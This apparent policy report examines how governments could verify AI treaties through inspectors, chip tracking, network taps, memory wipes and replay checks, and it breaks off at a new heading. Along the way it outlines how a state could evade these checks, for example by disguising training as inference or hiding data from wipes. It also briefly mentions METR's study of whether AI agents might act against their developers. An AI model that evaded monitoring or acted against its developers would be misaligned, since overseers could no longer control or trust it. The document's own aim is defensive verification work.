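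The claim about pressure combines established policy with speculation. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so at least one of the two governments can make AI development harder for the other. Choussat and Khoja also suggest sabotaging chip suppliers, corrupting a rival's training data, or attacking its AI chips as the Stuxnet computer worm attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges. They give no example of such methods persuading a major power to admit inspectors. The United States would also be able to apply more pressure than China, because it and its partners control more of the advanced chip supply chain.

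Choussat and Khoja expect the political will for a deal to appear if AI causes mass unemployment or helps terrorists build weapons, since both countries would suffer wherever the AI came from. They do not claim that either government would agree today. Their forecast is a reasonable account of why leaders might want a deal, but it gives less reason to think those leaders would accept foreign inspectors as part of it.

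### Classified sites and the line between research and inference

In an online discussion of the proposal, a reader objected that national security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology. A classified AI research site would not be on the inspectors' list. The authors replied that chip tracking should prevent any secret site from having enough chips to matter. They added that if a government refused access to a site that other governments could see, those governments could punish the refusal without knowing what was inside.

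Inspecting data centres has been compared to inspecting nuclear enrichment plants, which are hard to hide. When a country turns inspectors away from a plant, other states apply pressure and may even destroy it. The comparison is weak for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here. Both have nuclear weapons, so attacking a data centre in either would carry far greater risks than attacking a plant in a country without them. Milder pressure such as export controls remains possible, but a government might decide that a secret lead in AI was worth enduring it.

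The reader also doubted that anyone could separate research from inference by monitoring compute without inspecting it. The authors replied that outside monitoring only has to locate large collections of chips, because a refusal to explain their use is grounds for action. That reply covers sites that inspectors cannot enter, but the difficulty remains at sites they can enter. If a thousand copies of a model work overnight to design a better training method, the chips are doing inference, and a pod of 128 chips could run some of those copies without breaking any limit on its connections. To distinguish this research from ordinary customer work, inspectors would have to read the models' output, which might include a customer's private data or the company's most valuable ideas.

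### Sharing the research with everyone

The AI Futures Project proposes a more radical answer to the problem of secrecy, "total research transparency", as part of Plan A, its proposal for a deal between the United States and China to regulate advanced AI jointly. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, the group's Daniel Kokotajlo listed it as the plan's second principle, after buying time. Almost all research on frontier AI would become public, including the code, the algorithms and the results of experiments. Inspectors would then have almost no research secrets to give away.

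Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, nobody could directly view model weights, some training data or a small amount of other sensitive information. The weights would pass over a fast connection from research data centres to the inference data centres that serve users, which would release only the models' outputs. The plan would limit all other information leaving the research sites to about one megabyte a second and publish a copy of it. Stealing a terabyte of weights by this route would take the whole allowance for nearly 12 days, and the thief would have to disguise the weights in data that anyone could examine.

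Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which human inspectors would share the checking with monitoring devices. The United States and China would both station auditors and devices at the research sites. The auditors would make sure that the monitoring technology was installed and that nobody had tampered with it, while other auditors at chip factories would make sure that new chips went to monitored sites. The plan aims for the United States to be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips are at monitored sites, and for China to have similar confidence about America's.

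One reason the AI Futures Project gives for publishing the research is that a cheater might outwit a small group of overworked government auditors, but would find it much harder to prepare for every analysis that outside scientists and rival companies might run on public logs. The same concern about small teams applies to whole-lab inspection. The AI agents in Choussat and Khoja's proposal would help with the workload, but a small team would still decide what the agents looked for.

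Sharing would also weaken the motive to cheat. AI companies compete partly through secret algorithms, and a company would have less reason to develop a risky new method if its competitors could copy it immediately. The main drawback is that secret projects could copy it too. The AI Futures Project's very rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak with sharing, compared with 47% if auditors released only redacted reports, and 14% if researchers and auditors could not leave the site or send information out. The group accepts the larger leak because it worries more about governments writing bad rules than about secret projects.

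In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, explains the appeal of whole-lab inspection. The researcher had just helped to assess the risk that AI agents inside leading companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Participation was voluntary, and METR's access was much narrower than foreign inspectors would have under such inspection.

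METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the information. When they could consult a wider group, new considerations came up at once. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security by asking whether the owner knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. METR did report that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

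The METR researcher thinks total transparency would solve most of these problems. Outsiders would not have to know in advance which facts would matter. Once they agreed that a practice was dangerous, they could check the research to see whether a company was doing it. They could even enforce a vaguely worded principle, since competitors with the right expertise would notice when a company violated the spirit of the principle.

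Yet the METR researcher doubts that it will happen. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project also expects opposition from the leading companies and from large parts of the US executive branch. The METR researcher thinks a more limited system of outside auditors is more likely, and especially favors placing assessors inside the companies. Anthropic's promise in September to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access is a step in that direction, but those evaluators would not be working for a rival government.

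## The case for starting with inspection and adding technology in stages

Many verification researchers would start with inspectors and add privacy-preserving technology later, because they think different rules need different methods of verification. An inspector needs little more than an electricity meter to confirm that a data centre is switched off. Confirming that an operating data centre runs only approved models is much harder, because someone has to establish which model weights are on the chips, and companies guard their weights closely. Governments could therefore begin with rules that people can check, and adopt more detailed rules as the technology to check them becomes available.

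### What states could verify now

Ben Harack of Oxford University and 26 co-authors examined which AI agreements states could verify even in unfavourable conditions. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they make four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so a verifier has to cover small sites as well as large ones.
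- Algorithms improve quickly, so the same amount of compute soon produces much more capable models.
- Intelligence agencies and armed forces use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to regulate even this secret work in detail, so the checks have to protect state secrets.

A scheme that works under all four assumptions should also work under easier conditions. A first agreement that covered only commercial data centres would avoid the last two problems but leave out military sites, which is an obvious gap.

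The paper rates how well states could verify several kinds of agreement, first if governments adopted them immediately and then after five years of serious effort. States could already verify a project that pools their AI resources for a shared goal, or a deal to share AI chips or knowledge about AI risks if the sender accepted that the recipient might misuse them. The rating for rules about what data centres compute, which would include a training limit, rises from "no" to "yes" over the five years. The rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons rises only from "very limited" to "limited".

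The "no" supports the case for waiting, but none of the rated examples is a rule about simple physical facts, such as how many chips a site has or whether it is running. Harack and colleagues expect the answer to become "yes" within a few years of serious work, though the Institute for Progress finds that very few people are doing that work.

Harack and colleagues describe two technical routes. One uses the confidential computing features of existing chips, and the other adds new devices to a data centre's network. Both also need the kind of jointly overseen data centre that Harack proposes for state secrets. They think engineers might design and install some external devices after as little as several months of focused effort, but they leave open many questions about the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale. New features inside AI chips would take several years to make a difference,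 because the new chips would first have to become a meaningful share of the world's stock. A rival would also struggle to trust these chips, since nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

This plan uses inspectors both before the technology is ready and alongside it. Checks that rely on people are comparatively quick to set up, but Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable, and too great a security risk, to verify an agreement on their own. The technology also depends on inspection, because each side has to examine the other's hardware and then keep watching it for tampering. A government that refused to let any foreigner into its data centres could not use these tools either. So even someone who wants to wait for the technology has to accept some inspection eventually, and can object only to how much the inspectors see.

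### Why several independent checks matter

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how to check large-scale AI work, meaning the use of thousands of chips for several months, against a state determined to hide a violation. Baker and Kulp work at RAND, a US research organisation. They divide the task into four parts:

1. Confirm that the declared models and their outputs were the real products of the declared work.
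2. Confirm that the models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires.
3. Account for all large-scale use of the data centres that the verifier knows about.
4. Rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

They then propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own. Three use technology: security features inside AI chips, network taps that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

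The layers are useful together because they are largely independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three layers has a 40% chance of catching a particular violation. If they fail independently, a violator escapes all three about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If whatever defeats one layer also defeats the others, the violator escapes 60% of the time, the same as with one layer.

A small, carefully chosen team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, which is a reason not to rely on people alone. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well those accomplices lie. Loyal staff cannot stop a properly secured network tap from recording a training run, so adding one would probably improve detection more than adding another round of interviews. But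 taps have weaknesses too, and proving from a cluster's traffic that it ran only the declared job is still an unsolved problem.

According to Baker and colleagues, a state could probably get around all three technological layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, though it is unclear how much assurance. Baker and colleagues say that confidence in the technology depends on solving a list of research problems, running pilot projects and paying skilled teams to attack the designs, and they do not promise that it will be ready by a given date.

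The six methods include only those that could keep models, data and code confidential, so whole-lab inspection is not among them. Inspectors who read a company's job logs would add another source of evidence, but it would be only partly independent of the interviews, because a state that told engineers what to say could also tell them what to write in the logs.

### The evidence each rule needs

The table compares six rules governments might adopt. The second column gives the least evidence that would satisfy a suspicious rival, and the last shows what the rival would learn if people collected that evidence without privacy-preserving tools.

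| Rule | Least evidence needed | Could inspectors supply it now? | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut a site down | Almost no power use, and a visit to confirm that the chips are off or gone | Yes | The site's size and equipment |
| No large training on declared chips | A chip count, plus either cables too slow for a large run or an account of nearly all chip-hours | Yes for the count and cables; doubtful for the chip-hours | The site's layout, and possibly its job records |
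| Inference only | Evidence that the chips answer requests and never adjust weights | Partly, by limiting connections; small training runs could escape notice | Traffic patterns, and some code and user data if inspectors check samples |
| Approved models only | The identity of the weights that the chips are using | No, unless they trust the owner's records or handle the weights | Possibly the weights themselves |
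| Forbidden uses | The content of requests and answers, or a trusted program that screens them | Only by reading them | Customers' data and state secrets |
| Restrictions on research | What researchers are working on, and the code of their experiments | Partly, through interviews, whistleblowers and code reviews | Unpublished research ideas |

Inspectors can enforce the first rule with existing equipment. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 700 watts, so a site with 10,000 of them uses about seven megawatts before cooling. The owner could not easily hide that load from an inspector at the power supply. The inspector does not need to know what the chips computed before, and a government that feared espionage could remove its data before the visit.

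Inspection alone is no longer enough at the second rule. Inspectors could count chips and check cables, as Scher and Thiergart propose, but some owners need fast connections for permitted work. At those sites, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing, either by relying on the company's records or by installing devices that collect evidence independently.

Secrecy becomes a serious problem with the fourth rule. A file name does not prove which model a chip is running, and an inspector who could read the weights could also copy them. A cryptographic fingerprint would let the inspector compare the weights with an approved list without reading them. The inspector would still need evidence that the chips had used only those weights, and providing that evidence is one of the main purposes of privacy-preserving technology.

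One set of devices might cover several of these rules. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes a design that uses network taps to collect evidence about a data centre's work and commit the owner to that evidence. The verifier then picks random samples to be checked in a sealed environment. The same records could show whether chips are doing inference or training, whether they run only approved models, and whether anyone is using the models for a forbidden purpose. If the design works, governments could install the equipment to enforce a simple rule and later adopt stricter tests without rebuilding every site.

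The difficulty of verifying restrictions on research depends on which experiments are forbidden, so these restrictions do not all belong at the end of this scale. If a forbidden experiment needs thousands of chips, the methods for finding large training runs would help. If it needs only a few, the verifier has to learn about it from people or their code. Possible methods include search warrants and reviews of training code, but some are not ready for use and others may prove undesirable.

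MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would enforce a ban on research towards superintelligence mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since a new algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. They would have to understand the code to do this, so even a treaty that starts with simple checks on chips would expose some technical secrets.

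### A treaty that begins with strict limits

MIRI's proposed treaty would forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since MIRI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much compute.

To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor all large clusters. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Data centres with more than 10,000 chips could stay where they are if their owners added the necessary security. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move into a manageable number of shared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, or sell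 them to the government.

Registration would begin with the largest clusters, because they could break the limit soonest:

| Cluster size (H100 chips or equivalent) | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Registration deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | about 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | about 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | about 2 years | Year 2 |

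These times assume that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, two and a half times the speed in the earlier examples. The registration deadlines closely match these times, so most clusters would have to register before they could finish a forbidden run. The largest sites could finish one within hours, so inspectors would need to be on site when the treaty took effect. The lower threshold is much harder to enforce, because a 16-chip cluster could pass 10²² FLOP in about a week, long before it had to register.

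A lower cap also makes it harder for inspectors to account for a site's time. At the slower chip speed, the 10,000-chip site from the previous section would need about 29 days for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but less than three days for 10²⁴. To rule out the shorter run, which would take under 1% of the site's year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of its chip-hours. A team reading job logs probably could not do that if the state were falsifying them. Limits on connections are more promising, because a separate pod of 128 chips would need about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller pods would need longer.

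The drafters want inspectors to begin with continuing physical access to the chips, because they doubt that anyone can reliably check how the chips are used without it. Meanwhile, the parties would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips. These would allow finer checks, so owners could use their chips for more purposes with fewer inspections. The drafters would therefore start the limit without waiting for the technology, and later use the technology to make the limit less restrictive.

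The treaty restricts research partly to keep its FLOP cap meaningful as algorithms improve. The drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a cluster one twenty-seventh of the original size could train an equally capable model in the same time.

The treaty comes with a six-stage path, which the drafters call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

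1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, begin tracking chips and fund verification research.
2. They open secure communication channels, tell each other where their data centres are once a year, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to check how chips are used.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. The parties use the time it provides to work on making superintelligence safe.
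6. They put the solutions into practice.

Binding limits therefore come only at the fourth stage, after the parties have tested their checks. Governments would have to wait for the limits, but they would spend that time building trust and trying out methods that might include inspectors. They would not need every device to be perfect. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September resembles one item from the second stage. Neither government has announced anything like the yearly disclosure of data centres, which would be more useful for enforcing a cap.

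These proposals share some authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. Aaron Scher of MIRI helped write both the treaty and Harack's report, and Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute co-wrote both Harack's report and Baker's.

### A plan that pauses training and then resumes it

Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also starts with a blunt rule. According to a newsletter's *Executive summary* of the plan, the United States and China would first declare their computing infrastructure. Then the whole world would pause all new training runs, probably by restricting chips to inference. Training would resume after long negotiations.

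The later regime would be much more permissive. Astral Codex Ten describes a push in the early 2030s to train more capable AI at monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that both countries would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, they would stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant humans and spend roughly ten years solving the remaining safety problems with help from those AI systems.

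The verifier would need different evidence at each stage. During the pause, it mainly has to distinguish inference from training. Once training resumes, it also has to judge how capable each new model is and whether a research project is within the rules. Under Plan A, most of the research would be published, which would make the second task easier. If the monitoring tools came late, governments could extend the pause, but that would delay the benefits of new models.

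Even the first stage may need equipment that does not exist yet. Astral Codex Ten puts the monitoring technology one or two years away. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo urges engineers to build kits that would restrict existing data centres to inference. The interviewer places the decision to pursue Plan A in 2028 or 2029, which would leave time to prepare if the work started soon. In a sudden crisis, governments would have to use cruder methods, such as sending inspectors to disconnect cables or shut down sites whose work they could not check.

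Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Plan A estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Political agreement is a bigger problem, and Plan A puts the chance of something like its proposal happening at only 5–20%. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. An early rule could require AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20% for research. American auditors could check this without Chinese inspectors, so the problem of foreign inspection could wait.

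What the agreement limits also affects how much verification technology it needs. Plan A would slow the development of better algorithms while allowing the world's supply of compute to grow. *Additional research for Plan A*, by a member of the AI Futures Project, mentions a criticism from the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the extra compute "dry tinder" because companies could quickly redirect it to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. The paper suggests considering a version that mainly limits compute, and says it would be easier to enforce. That version would also suit an early agreement better, because inspectors can count chips but have no similar way to measure progress in algorithms.

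### A temporary regime could become permanent

Governments might adopt weak checks as a temporary measure and never replace them. Leaders might lose interest in paying for better verification once they had announced an agreement. A state that had found a way to cheat would also have a reason to block improvements that might expose it.

MIRI's drafters recognize that treaties are hard to change, noting that states have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and have never formally amended the Outer Space Treaty. Their treaty would let a technical body change thresholds and verification methods without a formal amendment, and it would require a review conference every three years. But the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, could veto the technical body's changes, so the arrangement would make upgrades easier when both countries want them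 and would not help much if they disagreed.

The danger depends partly on how strict the temporary regime is. If the first stage only requires governments to announce large training runs, companies can carry on almost as before and will have little reason to improve the checks. A ban on all new training would cost them a lot of money, so they would have a strong interest in tools that allowed some training to resume. Both MIRI's treaty and Plan A create this incentive, because better verification would let companies do more.

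A strict regime is more likely to collapse than to become permanent. The *Executive summary* of Plan A says a complete pause would almost certainly fall apart within a few years or decades, and the race would then resume. Governments would therefore need to know early which tests the new tools had to pass and which restrictions they would relax once the tools passed. Otherwise, each side could keep changing its demands, and companies would have no reason to expect the pause to end.

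### Whether staging concedes the case for waiting

Supporters of whole-lab inspection might worry that a staged plan gives opponents of a limit an excuse to delay. If researchers admit that governments will eventually need better technology, a reluctant president could promise to act when it is ready. Someone who favours waiting could even cite the staged plan as proof that a limit has to wait, because its authors do not trust inspectors to enforce the detailed rules.

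Some rules do have to wait for verification technology. Inspectors alone cannot confirm that rivals run only approved models while letting them keep those models secret, or check for forbidden uses without reading private conversations. Harack and colleagues are right that these problems need devices, a secure place to analyse the evidence, and several years of work.

But an earlier rule doesn't have to wait for technology that only a later one needs. A government can verify that a data centre has closed without being able to verify which model it would run if it reopened. Inspectors could also enforce a cap on training where owners accept slow connections between small groups of chips, but they would struggle at sites that keep fast connections and answer to a government willing to falsify records. Starting early would also help the later stages, because the technical schemes need registered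 chips, secure sites and trained inspectors.

The hardware might never work, which is the most pessimistic estimate that the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports. In that case, a staged plan would leave governments with blunt rules that they might not tolerate for long, while waiting would leave them with no limit at all. Waiting is the better choice only if a blunt limit would do more harm than having none, or if its failure would ruin the chance of a better agreement later. Starting with inspection also requires both governments to admit enough foreign inspectors to make the first rule credible, a political condition that better engineering can't remove.

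## How far privacy-preserving verification has got

Privacy-preserving verification has reached the stage of detailed designs, tests of individual parts and small pilots. The tools described here check only declared compute. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a June 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, is the most detailed design for equipment that would fit existing data centres. Cankaya's goal is for the equipment to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10% as much as the chips it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built the whole system.

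### One request, from capture to answer

Suppose a user sends a question to a model in a monitored data centre. The chips that answer it belong to a pod, a group of chips whose only connection to the outside runs through a network tap. The system collects evidence all the time:

1. The question enters the pod and the answer leaves it. The tap copies both, mixed with everything else on the cable, without working out which data belong to which file.
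2. The tap converts each group of data packets into a hash, a cryptographic fingerprint that does not reveal the data.
3. The hashes travel out along an optical fibre that splits in two, so the prover and the verifier get identical copies. These hashes are the commitments, and they would expose any later change to the prover's record of the traffic.
4. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
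5. The prover stores the traffic, with a list of what each part of it was.

At this point the verifier knows almost nothing about the computation. It can test the evidence at any time while the prover still has the traffic:

1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed group of computers inside the prover's data centre.
2. The prover enters the matching traffic and the details needed to repeat the computation.
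3. The prover, the verifier and a third party each have their own computer in the sealed group. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes and runs the computation again.
4. Each computer tests the job against the agreed rules, such as whether it was inference and whether the model was on an approved list.
5. If the computers agree, a short answer in a format fixed in advance goes to both sides.

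The prover fails the check if the traffic is missing or does not match its hash. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the prover may have lied about the job, or something may have malfunctioned. If the three computers disagree, they release nothing and the two sides investigate.

Cankaya thinks rival states have almost no chance of agreeing on a processor that both trust, so the two governments share only simple optical parts, and neither has to trust a chip that the other supplied. The splitter, for example, can be two glass fibres fused together, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. The design still needs cameras, guards and random inspections, because an extra cable or a hidden radio would let data bypass the tap.

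### What the taps still lack

Network taps are ordinary commercial equipment. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic. A treaty would need taps that also hash the traffic at full speed and resist attack by a state. Cankaya considers hashing at this speed mostly solved in research but knows of no commercial product that does it.

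The taps also need a "warden", a device that rewrites the timing and headers of data packets so that the prover cannot hide messages in them. Researchers at Rice University have built one on a reprogrammable switch. Nobody has built a version with its logic fixed in the circuit, which would be harder to subvert. It is also unknown how much traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre. Cankaya's cost estimate holds only if the total is at most about 100 times the traffic from users.

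In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a tap on every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world. Each tap's hashes would come from several processors that check each other. A tap in that position makes it harder to get the results of a secret job out of the cluster but, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge, does not directly prevent the job.

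Taps also suit inference better than training. A pod of a few hundred chips can run inference on its own, so not much data has to cross its boundary. To monitor a permitted training run, the verifier would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap its internal cables, which carry far more data.

### How a small sample can catch a large violation

Checking every computation would double the cost of running the data centre, or worse. Suppose instead that the verifier checks each computation with probability p, and that the prover carries out k illicit ones. Each illicit computation escapes with probability 1 − p, and all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

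P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If checking a computation took ten times as much computing as the original, a site could check one computation in 1,000 by setting aside 1% of its computing power. The factor of ten and the 1% are both rough assumptions. The table shows how the odds of detection change with the number of illicit computations.

| Illicit computations (k) | Caught if p = 0.001 | Caught if p = 0.0001 |
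|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

A large training run would be unlikely to evade spot checks. Processing a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) takes a large model roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the rules capped each recorded computation at that size, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need ten million of them. Checking one computation in a million would then have about a 99.995% chance of catching the run.

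If 3,000 random checks all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the recorded computations were illicit, however large the site is. This is enough to deter a covert adversary, a cheater who gains only by staying undetected, as long as being caught would have serious consequences.

But the formula applies only to computations that leave a record, and only if checking an illicit one always exposes it. Raising p does not help catch a job that never sends anything past the tap. Bandwidth limits and memory wipes are mainly meant to make such jobs slow or useless.

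Checks could also fail when nobody has cheated. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, so if a software bug or stray memory error made one check in a million fail, the verifier would get a few false alarms every day. A cheater could then blame a failed check on a glitch. The two sides would have to measure the normal rate of faults during testing and agree in advance how to investigate failed checks.

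### Limiting the traffic between racks

Two networks usually connect the racks of chips in a data centre. During training, chips use the backend network to exchange corrections to the model's weights. The frontend network carries questions and answers. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would remove the backend network from sites reserved for inference. That would achieve little by itself, because the frontend network is probably only about four times slower. The verifier would also have to limit frontend traffic into and out of each rack.

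An online assessment of Plan A's verification methods suggests limiting data transfer to 10 megabytes a second per rack. Its author, who is not a specialist, used ChatGPT to estimate that inference needs only a few megabytes a second. A full set of corrections for a model with a trillion weights would be about a trillion bytes, which would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to send at that rate. Ordinary training exchanges corrections after every step, and a step takes perhaps ten seconds, so the limit would slow it about 10,000-fold.

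A cheater would choose a method that communicates less, such as SparseLoCo, in which each rack trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally sends out a compressed summary of its changes. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, trained it this way, compressing the updates 146-fold and sending them every 30 steps. With a trillion weights, each update would be about 27 gigabytes and take 46 minutes to send after five minutes of computing, so training would be only about ten times slower. This may underestimate the slowdown, because Covenant-72B used 20 copies of the model and a large data centre would need thousands.

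The slowdown needed depends on how many chips escape monitoring altogether. If hidden chips made up 0.1% of the world's compute, the optimistic end of the AI Futures Project's range, slowing the monitored chips more than 1,000-fold would add little, because a cheater would do better with the hidden ones. If hidden chips made up 1.5%, that limit would be about 67-fold, so a tenfold slowdown is too little in either case.

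*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, an August 2026 design from the verification startup Lucid Computing, estimates a much larger effect. Each pod would be a rack of 72 chips, limited to 125 megabytes a second in each direction. A router would send every request to a random pod, so a cheater could not reliably pass data from one chosen pod to another. Lucid estimates that training a model with 60 trillion weights, about ten times the size of the largest current models, would take at least 350 times as long as normal. An AI research tool produced the calculation, and Lucid has not yet built the system or tested it against attacks.

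Lucid Computing's estimate is higher than the tenfold one, even though its limit is looser, because its example model does not fit in a rack. Training requires at least 8 bytes of fast memory per weight, so the example's 60 trillion weights need at least 480 terabytes, and a rack has 13.5 terabytes. The cheater would have to spread one copy of the model over at least 36 racks and pass data constantly between them. A model with a trillion weights needs only 8 terabytes, so each rack could hold its own copy and exchange data with the others only rarely. Lucid presents the design as a barrier to models larger than today's and says it gives weaker guarantees for smaller ones.

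This is a serious limitation for a FLOP cap. At the speed Lucid assumes, one rack could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 40 days without sending anything to another rack. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one rack about 13 months. Traffic limits would have to be combined with smaller pods or some way of checking what each rack is doing.

Reinforcement learning creates a different problem. A model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores, and most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer who generates attempts on 95% of its compute, all of it monitored, and secretly updates the weights on the other 5%. The new weights still have to return to the monitored racks, so the limit on incoming traffic matters as much as the limit on outgoing traffic. The incoming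 limit will be hard to keep low if customers want models that process video or operate a computer from images of its screen.

The post names three measures, any one of which would persuade its author that checks on inference could slow training substantially:

- a proof that accounts for more than 95% of a site's computing or memory
- memory wipes every few minutes
- replay that leaves less than 0.01% of the traffic available for hidden messages

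According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, no demonstration known to its author had reached any of them.

### Wiping the memory

A secret training run has to store its progress somewhere. If the verifier regularly makes the prover erase each rack's memory and allows only approved weights to be reloaded, the run loses any progress stored there.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains how a verifier can confirm the erasure without trusting the computer. The verifier sends a starting number, and the prover has to calculate enough numbers from it to fill the entire memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer, which is long enough to read a stored number but too short to recalculate it. If the answers are right and on time, the memory must be full of these numbers and so cannot hold anything else.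 All the connected machines have to do this at once, or the prover could move its data from one to another.

Reports that a rack takes about 24 hours to wipe are based on a test of a single one-terabyte drive. Amodo took about 95 minutes to fill it, because the drive slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed. Amodo scaled that result up to a newer Nvidia system with 15 terabytes of storage and got more than 24 hours. It estimates that wiping one server in such a rack, without the drives, would take 43 minutes, a figure also scaled up from smaller tests. The largest complete demonstration it describes was on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, where the program erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory as well as an attached drive.

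A wipe can also miss some of the storage. Drives contain spare capacity that the computer cannot normally reach, and a prover willing to alter the drive's software could hide data there. The assessment of Plan A estimates from Amodo's figures that a wipe would miss about 110 terabytes across a whole rack, enough to hold more than 13 copies of the training state of a trillion-weight model. Amodo expects a minimal operating system to bring the unwiped total below about one gigabyte, but if the 110-terabyte estimate is right, that will be impossible while the drives stay in the rack.

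The best remedy may be to keep the drives elsewhere and reload approved weights after each wipe. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would then take up about 3% of the site's working time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes a wipe every few minutes, which would be impossible at that speed. Less frequent wipes could still help if traffic were also limited. With a limit of 10 megabytes a second, a cheater could not send out a full update of a trillion-weight model between daily wipes, but could send compressed updates.

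### Replay and the rounding problem

Replay works best if a repeated computation gives exactly the same output as the original. AI chips make this difficult because they round the result of each addition. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore change the total slightly, and the order depends partly on how many users' requests the chip is handling together. These mismatches would cause false alarms, and a cheater could hide messages in them.

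*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how a verifier can reproduce the output of inference exactly, even on different hardware, without slowing the original computation. The owner has to record the type of chip, the weights, the software, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. The method fails if the software uses operations that add numbers in an order that can vary between runs.

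Cankaya demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights, which is very small by current standards. The paper estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, running continuously, could check enough samples for a site of any size. The demonstration software was not built for speed, so the estimate needs testing on larger models.

Training would need its own version of this method. The AI developers DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already use software that makes their training runs repeatable. DeepSeek describes the overhead as minimal and Thinking Machines puts it at 5%, so repeatability probably won't be the main obstacle.

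### Replay on the verifier's hardware

If the verifier owns the replay computer, it can read the program that the computer runs, including the weights. The heavy computation can even run on an ordinary AI server that neither side trusts. In Cankaya's design, a small secure device gives this server the inputs but not the output that the prover claimed, so a compromised server could not simply repeat the expected answer.

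A verifier cannot always tell from reading a program whether it trains a model. A prover could disguise the code or invent a new training method, and computer scientists have proved that no general test can classify every program correctly. Plan A avoids this problem with a list of inference programs and sets of weights approved in advance. The verifier only has to check that each sampled job used an approved program and approved weights. Developers would need approval for each new version of their software, which could slow legitimate work.

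This method gives the verifier the strongest evidence, at the price of letting a rival's machine handle the prover's code and its users' data.

### Replay on the prover's hardware

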